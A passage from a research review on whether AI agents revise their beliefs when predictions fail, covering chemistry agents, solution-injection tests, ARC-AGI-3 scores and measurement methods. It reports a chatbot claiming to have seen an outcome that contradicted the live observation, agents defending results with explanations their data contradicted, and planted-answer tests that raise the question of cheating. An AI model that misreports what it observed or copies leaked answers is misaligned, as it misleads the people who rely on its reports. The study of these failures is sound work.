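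The agent explained the failure away by blaming the auxiliary hypothesis that the simulator was accurate. A simulator can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the proposed structure, so simulator error did little to explain the mismatch. In another run, the same model obtained a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one, then ignored the list and guessed structures one at a time.

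A model can also misreport what it observed. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a video in which the YouTuber FatherPhi asked chatbots what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. They predicted that the free end would swing down. FatherPhi then showed them live that he could hold the pen level with one hand. ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen "rotate exactly as expected". A model that replaces the observation with its prediction has no prediction failure to explain.

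### What the percentages mean

The figure of 68 per cent is the share of runs in which the agent left at least one piece of evidence unused, so it can be high even if agents use most of their evidence. An agent that collects 20 results in each run and has a 95 per cent chance of using each one would still leave something unused in 64 per cent of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the three models at the tasks but had the highest rate, possibly because it also used its tools the most.

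Agents left evidence unused in 82 per cent of runs on standard procedures and in 60 per cent of runs that required hypotheses. Some of this does no harm, because many results in standard procedures only confirm that a step worked. The rates are also hard to judge without the same figures for human chemists.

The agents used contradictory evidence to change their output in 26 per cent of all annotated runs, which Science News reports as "only 26 percent of the time". Those runs include some in which nothing contradicted the agent, such as when its first hypothesis was correct and it had no reason to revise it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41 per cent of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 per cent, which suggests that it responded to contradictions more often than it ignored them. For GPT-4o, the two figures were about equal.

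The annotation method could also have made the agents look worse. The patterns for unused evidence and unchanged beliefs depend on links being absent from the diagram. Ríos-García and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to leave out any link it was unsure about, and it read each run in short overlapping sections, so it could have missed connections between distant steps. Three experts reviewed the labels for 25 runs and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them, but an expert who checks the links in a diagram may not notice that one is missing.

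The individual cases are more convincing than the totals, because an agent that rejects a compound and then submits it has clearly made a mistake, however often this happens. Such an agent also resembles the game-playing models whose moves did not follow from their stated beliefs.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when given the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including the reasoning and results. One or two steps were enough to improve performance on one standard task, building a model to predict the properties of materials. When the agents had to identify compounds or dissolved metals, they improved only if they received nearly the whole solution.

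### Missing what one was not looking for

An agent may also fail to revise its plans because it ignores information it did not ask for. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) use the term "environmental curiosity" for the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They measured it by planting a complete solution to the task where the agent was likely to see it, a method called solution injection.

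In two of the researchers' three benchmarks, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated emails, calendars and other apps, it was available through a command described in the instructions as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers recorded how often an agent saw the file or command, and how often it then opened or used it. The table gives the range across the models GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Command A Reasoning.

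| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

Giving the file a clearer name made no difference. When the file on SWE-Bench was called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md, GPT-OSS-120B opened or used it in 7 per cent of runs.

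More reasoning helped on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the planted solution in 11 per cent of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37 per cent at its highest, but on AppWorld the figure stayed below 1 per cent at every setting. Telling the model to explore its surroundings and investigate every file also raised its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench, from 23 to 37 per cent, and the model solved more of the original tasks, which had no planted solution.

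Engländer and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B used a planted solution less often on SWE-Bench when it had a file-editing tool as well as a command line. Its use of the solution fell from 17 to 11 per cent in one harness and from 16 to 8 per cent in another. The researchers suggest that models have learned to apply the editing tool without looking around first.

Training on a narrow set of tasks also seems to reduce curiosity. The researchers trained one version of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a wider range of command-line tasks. On the first attempt, the AppWorld version completed 44 per cent of AppWorld tasks, compared with 35 per cent for the broadly trained version. But over ten attempts, the AppWorld version used the planted solution at least once in only 27 per cent of tasks, compared with 42 per cent for the broadly trained version. By then the broadly trained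 version had also caught up in task completion, completing 69 per cent of tasks at least once, compared with about two-thirds for the AppWorld version.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that making agents more curious consistently improves their performance on the original benchmarks. Their results with prompts support this, but their results with the editing tool do not, because the tool made agents less likely to use the planted solution and more likely to fix the bugs. An agent with a reliable method may have less need to explore.

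### Should an agent use a leaked answer?

The low figures could reflect good behaviour, because an agent may be right not to use a solution it happens to find. A developer testing a coding agent would usually consider it cheating to copy a leaked answer, and an unknown script may be dangerous to run.

The agents' reasoning shows little sign that they ignored the solution because they suspected a trap or preferred their own approach. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the runs in which GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-4.7 itself saw the solution but did not use it. The classifier found no run in which the agent suspected a trap, and in at most 5 per cent of these runs on any benchmark did it find that the agent said it preferred its own approach. Most often, the reasoning did not mention the solution at all. When the researchers interrupted GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench to ask whether anything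 it had observed might be relevant, its use of the solution rose from 37 to 53 per cent.

An agent trying to avoid cheating could have told the user that someone had left the answer in the folder. But training may have taught these models to ignore such files without writing down a reason, and a classification based on their written reasoning would miss this.

A bigger problem with treating these results as evidence about belief revision is that a planted solution, though surprising, does not show that the agent's plan is wrong. An agent that ignores the file containing the solution and fixes the bug correctly has not kept a false belief. By contrast, if the purchasing agent looked for its parcel on the tracking page and overlooked a notice that the page had not been updated since Monday, it would blame the supplier because it had missed evidence about the tracker. The experiments make this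 kind of oversight plausible but do not test it directly.

### A wrong theory that wins

An agent that ignores evidence against its theory usually loses in ARC-AGI-3, the set of small computer games that Rodionov's coding agent played. The 135 environments in the set have no instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Later levels can add new rules. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people.

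ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18 per cent. Both models could identify what an action did but often failed to infer a general rule from it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

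In the game ka59, the player has two characters and two targets. Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus 4.7 developed its theory into "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

Winning the first level was weak evidence for the teleport theory, because the same clicks would also have won under the real rules. To test the theory, Opus 4.7 needed to click somewhere that the theory and the real rules predicted different results. It had little reason to do this while it was winning, and by the second level it was using the theory to choose all its moves.

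GPT-5.5 made nearly the opposite mistake in the same game. It correctly identified the two targets and a second character it could switch to, but never committed to this idea. In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, it noticed the mirror effect but kept returning to comparisons with Tetris, Pong and other games. According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. Abandoning theories more quickly might have helped Opus 4.7, but would probably have made GPT-5.5 worse.

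These descriptions may not match how GPT-5.5 played in the normal test. Its reasoning was not visible there, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode designed to produce explanations. Coding agents also did the first review of the traces, although a person checked the findings.

### Forgetting as a cause

Some of the failures to learn came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters.

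OpenAI changed both settings, so that its model GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and received a summary of older material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. An agent that no longer has a record of why it adopted a theory will struggle to tell which part of the theory a failed prediction counts against. GPT-5.5 may have repeatedly reopened old questions for a similar reason.

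OpenAI obviously wants its models to score well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard harness to compare models fairly. But the result matters to the question of whether a model can revise its beliefs, because the standard harness also measured how well the model coped with losing its memory.

It also weakens one of the conclusions about AI scientists. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed the agents' faults to the models because the choice of harness accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. But the two harnesses they compared were both simple and kept a growing record of the conversation, so the comparison cannot show how much difference a better memory would have made.

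### From under 1 per cent to 100

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in July, at 30.2 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one, which preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised long conversations. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November and 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't name the harness for either. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came from an adapted set-up.

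| Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 99.9% | Adapted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 100% | Adapted |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 97.7% | Not stated |

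Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning setting at "none", it scored 35.2 per cent on the standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the adapted one. On the adapted harness at its highest reasoning setting, it completed 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed the same level.

GPT-6 Astra wrote its world model as notes in a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. In one game with extending arms, it recorded each arm's length and then a plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Wrong predictions are easier to detect with notes this precise than with a vague theory such as "this is like Tetris", because the notes imply exactly what the next screen should show.

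ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and later a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote its own script, sync_state.py, to compare its predictions with what it observed. Rodionov's harness had supplied a similar check.

This is the clearest evidence that the model looked for its own prediction failures and extended its world model as it played, but it comes from one game and a different harness than the official scores. The scores alone are not enough to tell how often GPT-6 Astra corrected a wrong theory, because a player who guessed the rules correctly at once would also score well.

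### Which conclusions still stand?

The new scores show that language-model agents can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, and that they do not necessarily need more practice than people. ARC Prize says that before the launch it had expected efficiency to continue to separate humans from AI. The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were specific to those models and the harness they ran in, and other models overcame them within months.

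AutumnBench's conclusion that frontier models lack a flexible understanding of their environment is now doubtful too. Like ARC-AGI-3, it uses small grid worlds with unknown rules, and it tested models from 2025. Settling the matter would require running the same tests on a current model, because a high score on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over completely. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's improvement and reports that independent tests suggest narrower gains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model builds symbolic world models. He mainly questions how robust this ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

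The games also leave out most of what makes prediction failures hard to interpret. The screen never shows false information, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nobody is trying to deceive the player. If a prediction fails, the player must be wrong about the rules or the current state of the game, so revising the model is nearly always the right response, even after a single failure.

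The purchasing agent cannot assume that its evidence is reliable, so it should not copy the habit of blaming its own model for every mismatch. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can find the right model from reliable evidence, but it does not test whether the agent can recognize unreliable evidence.

Some of the older tests come closer to this problem. AutumnBench has worlds with random events and tests in which a rule changes without warning. The 2025 models did better in the random worlds than in the deterministic ones, but the worlds also differed in other ways, so this does not show that the models understood chance. The laboratory tasks included conflicting evidence from several instruments, and the planted solutions tested whether agents noticed something they had not asked for. Neither of those studies included a model from the GPT-6 generation, so it is unknown whether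 GPT-6.2 Astra would still submit its compound after noticing the three extra hydrogen atoms.

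## How can good revision be measured?

An agent can complete its task with a wrong world model. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game while believing that clicks teleported its character, and other agents reached correct answers without noticing that a tool had given them false evidence. An agent can also revise its model well and still fail. Suppose the purchasing agent correctly concludes that its supplier has become slow and orders from a better one, but a storm delays the parcel. A test that scored only whether parts arrived on time would count the revision as a mistake.

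### Right answers for wrong reasons

Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem in 28 runs of coding agents, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with Gemini 2.5 models. The agents used a physics simulation of a light detector in ice to test whether photon arrival times could distinguish an electron passing the detector from a muon (a heavier relative of the electron). In four of the Claude runs and three of the Gemini runs, the agent reached a result that its data supported but defended it with an explanation that the data contradicted.

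Three of the Claude agents measured how much of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At 10 metres from the detector, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. In fact, the electrons' share was higher because their events had about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the event so that most of the others fell into its first quarter. When Eulig counted the photons in the first nanosecond instead, muons had the larger share, 0.37 against 0.17. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, the agents' measure no longer separated them.

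The table shows how often agents defended a correct result with a wrong explanation under each set of instructions.

| What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The research question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps to follow, including challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| A measure that works, with the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Background information containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

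All five Claude agents that received the false claim rejected it after looking at the data. One of them then chose a different measure and argued that muon light is spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. That agent would have passed a test that checked only whether agents give up a planted false belief.

Eulig proposes a "regime-shift" check. The tester works out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then compares that prediction with data. This check flagged four of the seven cases, and recalculating the results with a measure known to work flagged the other three. But Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they may do worse on new ones.

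The check can also flag a mismatch caused by chance. In one flagged case, a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent claimed that muon light is more spread out, found the opposite at 25 metres, and blamed scattering. Data pooled from many runs supported the original claim, so the mismatch was probably due to chance. The agent was wrong to blame scattering, but it would also have been wrong to abandon the claim.

These 28 runs prove that the problem exists, but they are too few to show how common it is. Newer models have replaced the ones Eulig tested, but the problem does not depend on the model, because many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations, as the position paper *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models* argues.

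### Scoring a prediction

In a better test, the agent gives a probability for each outcome before the observation, and the tester records these probabilities so that the agent cannot change them afterwards.

The tester then scores the forecast with a strictly proper scoring rule. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines this as a rule under which an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to

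(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the agent believes that a parcel has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time. If it reports 0.8, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting either 0.6 or 1 would raise this to 0.20. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, the agent would expect 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1, so it would do better by exaggerating.

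Surprisal is also a strictly proper score, and lower values are better. The table uses it to compare three agents that have just seen the first missing parcel. All three began with a 1 per cent probability that the supplier had switched to the slower service, and each now forecasts whether a second parcel will be missing on day five.

| Agent | Forecast that the parcel will be missing | Score if it is missing | Score if it arrives | Expected score |
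|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not revise | 2.5% | 5.3 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Follows Bayes' rule | 11.7% | 3.1 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.52 bits |
| Becomes certain of a switch | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The expected scores assume that the original probabilities were right. The Bayesian agent has the best expected score but never the best score on any single parcel. The agent that overreacted scores best if the parcel is missing, and the agent that ignored the evidence scores best if the parcel arrives. A tester therefore needs many forecasts to tell good revision from luck.

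Some common measures don't show whether an agent's probabilities are accurate. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) points out that AUROC only measures how well an agent ranks cases. If an agent halved a set of correct probabilities, they would all be wrong, but its AUROC would stay the same.

### Comparing the change with a reference

The tester also needs to know how far the belief should have moved. In the parcel example, the probability of a slower service should rise from 1 to 20 per cent, because the evidence favours it by 4.6 bits. An agent that raised the probability only to 5 per cent would have moved its log odds by 2.4 bits, about half as far as it should.

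The reference is easiest to calculate in an artificial environment. Samanta and colleagues divided film viewers into four types, based on real ratings, and had language models infer a viewer's type from one rating after another. They measured the error by the total variation distance,

½ × Σ | model's probability − Bayesian probability |

summed over the four types. For two hypotheses, a model that answered 95:5 when the Bayesian answer was 80:20 would have a distance of 0.15. The researchers warn that some gap was to be expected. Their reference used the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models saw only averages.

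Outside such environments, a tester can ask the agent for its prior and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, calculate the posterior these imply, and compare it with the posterior the agent reports. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) made this comparison and found significant differences in every group of respondents. The method tests only consistency, so an agent that believed tracking pages never fail could pass it and still blame the wrong thing.

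Another consistency test is to present the same evidence in a different order. If the order carries no information, the final belief should not change. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that writing out their reasoning made two models less sensitive to which evidence came first, by about half a deciban (a factor of 1.12 in the odds).

The martingale test, which checks whether an agent's changes of belief are predictable, needs no reference probabilities either. But errors in reading the beliefs can distort it. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the agent will seem to have overreacted. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a perfectly rational agent would then show a slope of

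−σ² / (Var(belief) + σ²)

instead of zero, where σ² is the variance of the reading errors. If true beliefs vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the errors have one of 5, the slope is −0.2. The paper corrects for this by using the previous reading, which has a separate error, to estimate the current belief.

### Following the belief into later decisions

An agent can state the right probability but hold it too firmly or too loosely. To measure this in their coin-flip study, Li and colleagues varied the share of heads in the old evidence (π) and in the new evidence (κ), then fitted

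new estimate = c + a × π + S × κ

With m new flips, the old belief counts as much as m × a / S flips. For a Bayesian who has seen 64 flips and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the old belief counts as much as 16 × 4 = 64 flips.

This method can reveal that a belief is superficial. Li and colleagues altered the internal activity of some models so that the models made the prediction they would have made after seeing a particular record of flips. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 real flips eliminated the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place.

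The last step is to check whether the agent acts differently. If the purchasing agent now believes that its supplier is slow, it should order earlier or from another supplier. If it doesn't, the tester can correct its belief directly. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) did this with agents that had ignored an observation, and the agents succeeded more often after the correction. This suggests that they knew how to act on the right belief but did not have it.

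### Testing with false observations

Park and colleagues note that the ReviseQA benchmark removes premises only when the answer should change, which favours models that always revise. A test of whether an agent can tell a bad world model from a bad observation must include cases of each.

Suppose two agents take a test in which the world model is wrong in half the cases and the observation is wrong in the other half. Agent A revises its model in 80 per cent of the cases where it should and 60 per cent of those where it should not. For agent B, the figures are 60 and 10 per cent. Agent A looks more responsive, but agent B is better at distinguishing a wrong model from a wrong observation.

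Signal detection theory measures this ability by d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a justified revision, and a false alarm is an unjustified one. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(60%) is 0.25 because 60 per cent of the area under the curve lies below the point 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that revises equally often whether or not revision is justified has a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the z values for the hit and false-alarm rates, and is positive if the agent is reluctant to revise.

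| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Revises when the model is wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Revises when the observation is wrong | 60% | 10% |
| d′ | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |
| Criterion c | −0.55 | 0.51 |
| Correct decisions overall | 60% | 75% |

Agent A can still be the better choice in some environments. If the model were at fault in 90 per cent of cases, A would decide correctly 76 per cent of the time and B only 63 per cent. But B could do better than A by revising more readily. If the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, B could revise in 80 per cent of the justified cases and only 24 per cent of the unjustified ones. It would then be right about 80 per cent of the time.

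*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how accuracy hides this difference. Two language models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark of when to use a tool, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

Instructions can change a model's caution without making it much better at telling cases apart. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether an AI had written a text, and told them either that 20 per cent of the texts came from AI or that 80 per cent did. Changing the stated figure moved c, which measures caution, by an average of 1.19, and d′, which measures the ability to tell cases apart, by only 0.14. Telling an agent to "be open to contrary evidence" might likewise make it revise more often whether or not revision is warranted.

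Short tests need a correction because a rate of 0 or 100 per cent makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of revisions and 1 to the number of cases. An agent that revised in 10 out of 10 cases would get a rate of 10.5/11, or 95 per cent.

The two kinds of case should look alike at first. For the purchasing agent, both could start with a blank tracking page, caused by a slow supplier in one and a broken tracker in the other. The agent must also be able to find out the cause, for example by having someone check the storeroom, because if all the evidence were identical, even a perfect reasoner would have a d′ of zero.

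Test cases that are too easy would make agents look better than they are. *MuSeToM* (2026), which tests models on whether a character in a story would change a belief, found that the models rejected irrelevant clues more reliably than plausible but insufficient ones.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built a test called BeliefTrack that measures part of good revision. In one task, a model lists the faults that could explain a series of readings from an electrical circuit, and a program calculates the correct list after each reading. Qwen3.5-9B failed in 43 per cent of problems where its list should have stayed the same and 63 per cent of those where it should have changed. The scoring is strict, because a model fails a problem if it makes an error in any of three attempts. If attempts were independent, an error rate of 17 per cent per attempt would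 produce the 43 per cent.

BeliefTrack labels each correction to an earlier reading, so the model does not have to discover that the reading was false. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) comes closer to the purchasing agent's problem. It gives robots reports that each list a source, time and confidence, and it includes cases where repeated reports should not count as independent confirmation.

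False observations change some correct beliefs. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents that had judged an image correctly were then given a wrong tool output. They switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 such cases (14 per cent). *ToolGate* treats this as a rough estimate because its automatic labels were unreliable.

### How to read a belief

All these measurements depend on knowing what the agent believes. The simplest method is to ask for a probability, but the answer can differ from the probabilities the model uses when it generates text. In Li and colleagues' study, the probability Llama 3.1 8B gave to the next flip when generating text closely followed a written record of 64 flips, but hardly responded when a source told the model how likely heads was. When the researchers asked the model for an estimate, its answer closely followed the source's claim but hardly responded to the record. A tester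 who used only one method would conclude that the model had ignored one of the two kinds of evidence.

Reasoning traces show which explanations an agent considered, and researchers have used them to count how often AI scientists ignore evidence. But a model may choose an action before writing it down, or leave its real reasons out of the trace.

Probes can show that a network's internal activity contains the relevant information, but the model may not use it. Behaviour shows what the agent was willing to act on, but it reflects preferences as well as beliefs. A purchasing agent might believe a supplier is slow but stay with it because its prices are low.

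Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, combined all four methods. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated where the model believed it was, and a separate calculation inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is then

expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

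with both values calculated from the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the purchasing agent is 86 per cent sure that its supplier is slow, and that staying with a slow supplier costs $400 while leaving a good one costs $100. Staying has an expected cost of $344 and leaving one of $14, so an agent that stays has a gap of $330.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned. The probes became less accurate after reasoning, so the improvement does not seem to come from a clearer picture of the grid. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

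The model often changed its preferred action while reasoning. Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about the grid at each stage, and the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where its preferred action changed. This does not mean that beliefs rarely matter, because the whole grid was visible and stayed the same while the model reasoned, so the model could find a better route while keeping a correct view of the grid.

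The size of the gap is also uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. If these values misrepresent the model's goals, some of the apparent gap is measurement error.

The reasoning text affected the model's choices. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's action an average probability of 60 to 67 per cent, compared with 13 to 17 per cent for its original action. But when the text clearly committed to an action, the model had nearly always settled on it earlier, typically by about 520 tokens (words or pieces of words). A tester who read only the reasoning text would therefore think the model changed its mind later than it did.

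### Beliefs that were never overturned

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a harness called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which makes an agent record its beliefs as it works. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability when it proposes it. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence, and every change is kept in a log. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported at 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below.

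They tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours, and why. The agent's confidence in one hypothesis, for example, rose from 0.45 to 0.83, while its confidence in a plausible textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A comparison agent without the protocol recorded no belief updates, but it had no tool for recording them, so it may still have revised its beliefs.

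Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended at 0.5 or higher and finished as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations. The agent may have given high probabilities only where they were warranted, or it may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured severely enough.

The protocol's design makes this result less surprising. New ideas started at an average probability of 0.35, while hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81. The agent could merge only hypotheses that already had a verdict or some evidence, so a high starting probability often reflected earlier tests. A hypothesis that starts at 0.81 also meets the threshold for support before the agent tests it further.

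If the agent had instead tested each hypothesis until it knew the truth, about one in five of those that started with a probability of 0.8 should have turned out false. Ten such hypotheses, if independent, would all turn out true 11 per cent of the time, and 20 would only 1 per cent of the time. But merged hypotheses are not independent because they share evidence, and the agent itself decided whether each piece of evidence was trustworthy. The final rules correctly predicted the preferred structures of some compounds the agent had not yet examined, which is better evidence for those rules than the agent's own probabilities.

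The record therefore cannot show whether the agent would give up a strong belief that was wrong. To find out, a tester could give the agent early results that make a false hypothesis look convincing, wait until the agent rates it above 0.7, and then provide reliable evidence against it. In matched runs, the hypothesis would be true and the contrary evidence would come from a faulty instrument that the agent could check.

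## Can agents be trained or built to learn from failed predictions?

Developers can change an agent's harness so that the agent has to write down what it expects and compare it with what happens, or they can train the language model itself. Both approaches have produced large gains, mostly in simulations where the observations are always true.

### Writing down the expectation

Agents in simulated homes often overlook what they have just been shown. In an example from *Seeing Isn't Believing*, an agent looking for a knife moves to a table, receives a list of objects that includes a knife, and then searches a drawer. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a fine-tuned agent ignored an observation in this way in 77 per cent of its failed runs and 7 per cent of its successful ones. When the researchers cut the record to the last two turns, agents still ignored the observation in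 95 per cent of the collected cases, so long histories were not the main cause.

The paper's remedy is called Estimate-Verify-Update. The agent keeps a short written summary of its beliefs, and after each action it takes three steps:

1. It writes what it expected the action to do.
2. It compares this with the observation and notes whether the two agree.
3. It rewrites the summary, then uses it to choose the next action.

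The researchers added this routine to several existing methods in three simulations. Success rates rose by 3.3 percentage points on average when they changed only DeepSeek V3.2's prompts, and by 10.4 points when they trained two small models to follow the routine. The largest gain was on simulated school science experiments, where a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 13.7 to 45.3 per cent. Its training examples also contained the extra reasoning, so richer examples may account for some of that gain.

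Extra thinking time does not seem to explain the results. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 completed 49.8 per cent of tasks with the routine and 46.3 per cent when told to reflect several times, even though reflection used more text. The difference is only about five tasks in 134.

It is less clear that the benefit comes from prediction. The paper describes the estimate as a forecast made before the agent sees the result, but its equation for the estimate includes the new observation. The household prompt also asks "What did you expect to see? What did you actually see?" after the result has arrived. By then, an agent can easily remember having expected whatever happened. One alternative in the study made the agent predict an action's result before taking it, and that version did worse. The benefit may therefore come mainly from making the agent restate what it has seen and what it now believes.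 A harness could test this by saving the forecast before carrying out the action.

The routine also has no step for checking whether an observation is accurate. That is fine in ALFWorld, where a knife that is listed is always there, but the researchers warn that beliefs may become unstable when feedback is noisy or ambiguous. A purchasing agent that followed the routine would notice that the blank tracking page contradicted its forecast, then record that the parcel had not come, without considering that the page might be faulty.

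### Looking for reasons not to act

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure called BlackSwan. It applies to any action that would change something, such as sending a payment. The harness holds the action back while the agent writes what the action should achieve and lists specific ways it could be wrong. The agent may look for evidence only after finishing this list, using actions that read information without changing anything. It must then mark each suspicion as true, false or impossible to settle before acting. If any is true, the agent must draft a different action.

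Suppose the purchasing agent wants to cancel an order because the tracking page is blank. It would write that cancelling will recover the money for a parcel that is not coming. It might suspect that the parcel is already in the storeroom, that the page is out of date, or that the supplier has emailed about a delay, and it would then have to check all three possibilities.

Oh and colleagues tested the procedure with the model Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld's simulated apps. The table gives the percentage of the harder tasks that each method completed.

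| Method | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct: acts at once | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| ACE: uses a playbook learned from earlier tasks | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| ACCORD: checks that the conditions for an action hold | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| BlackSwan | 84.7 | 81.5 |

ACCORD reports 69.8 per cent for its own version with reasoning, still about 15 points below BlackSwan. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38 to 51 per cent.

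A second experiment separated two features of the procedure: whether the agent looked for evidence against the action or for it, and whether it wrote down what to check before checking.

| What the agent considers | Written down first | Decided while checking |
|---|---|---|
| How the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for the action to be right | 76.0% | 72.6% |

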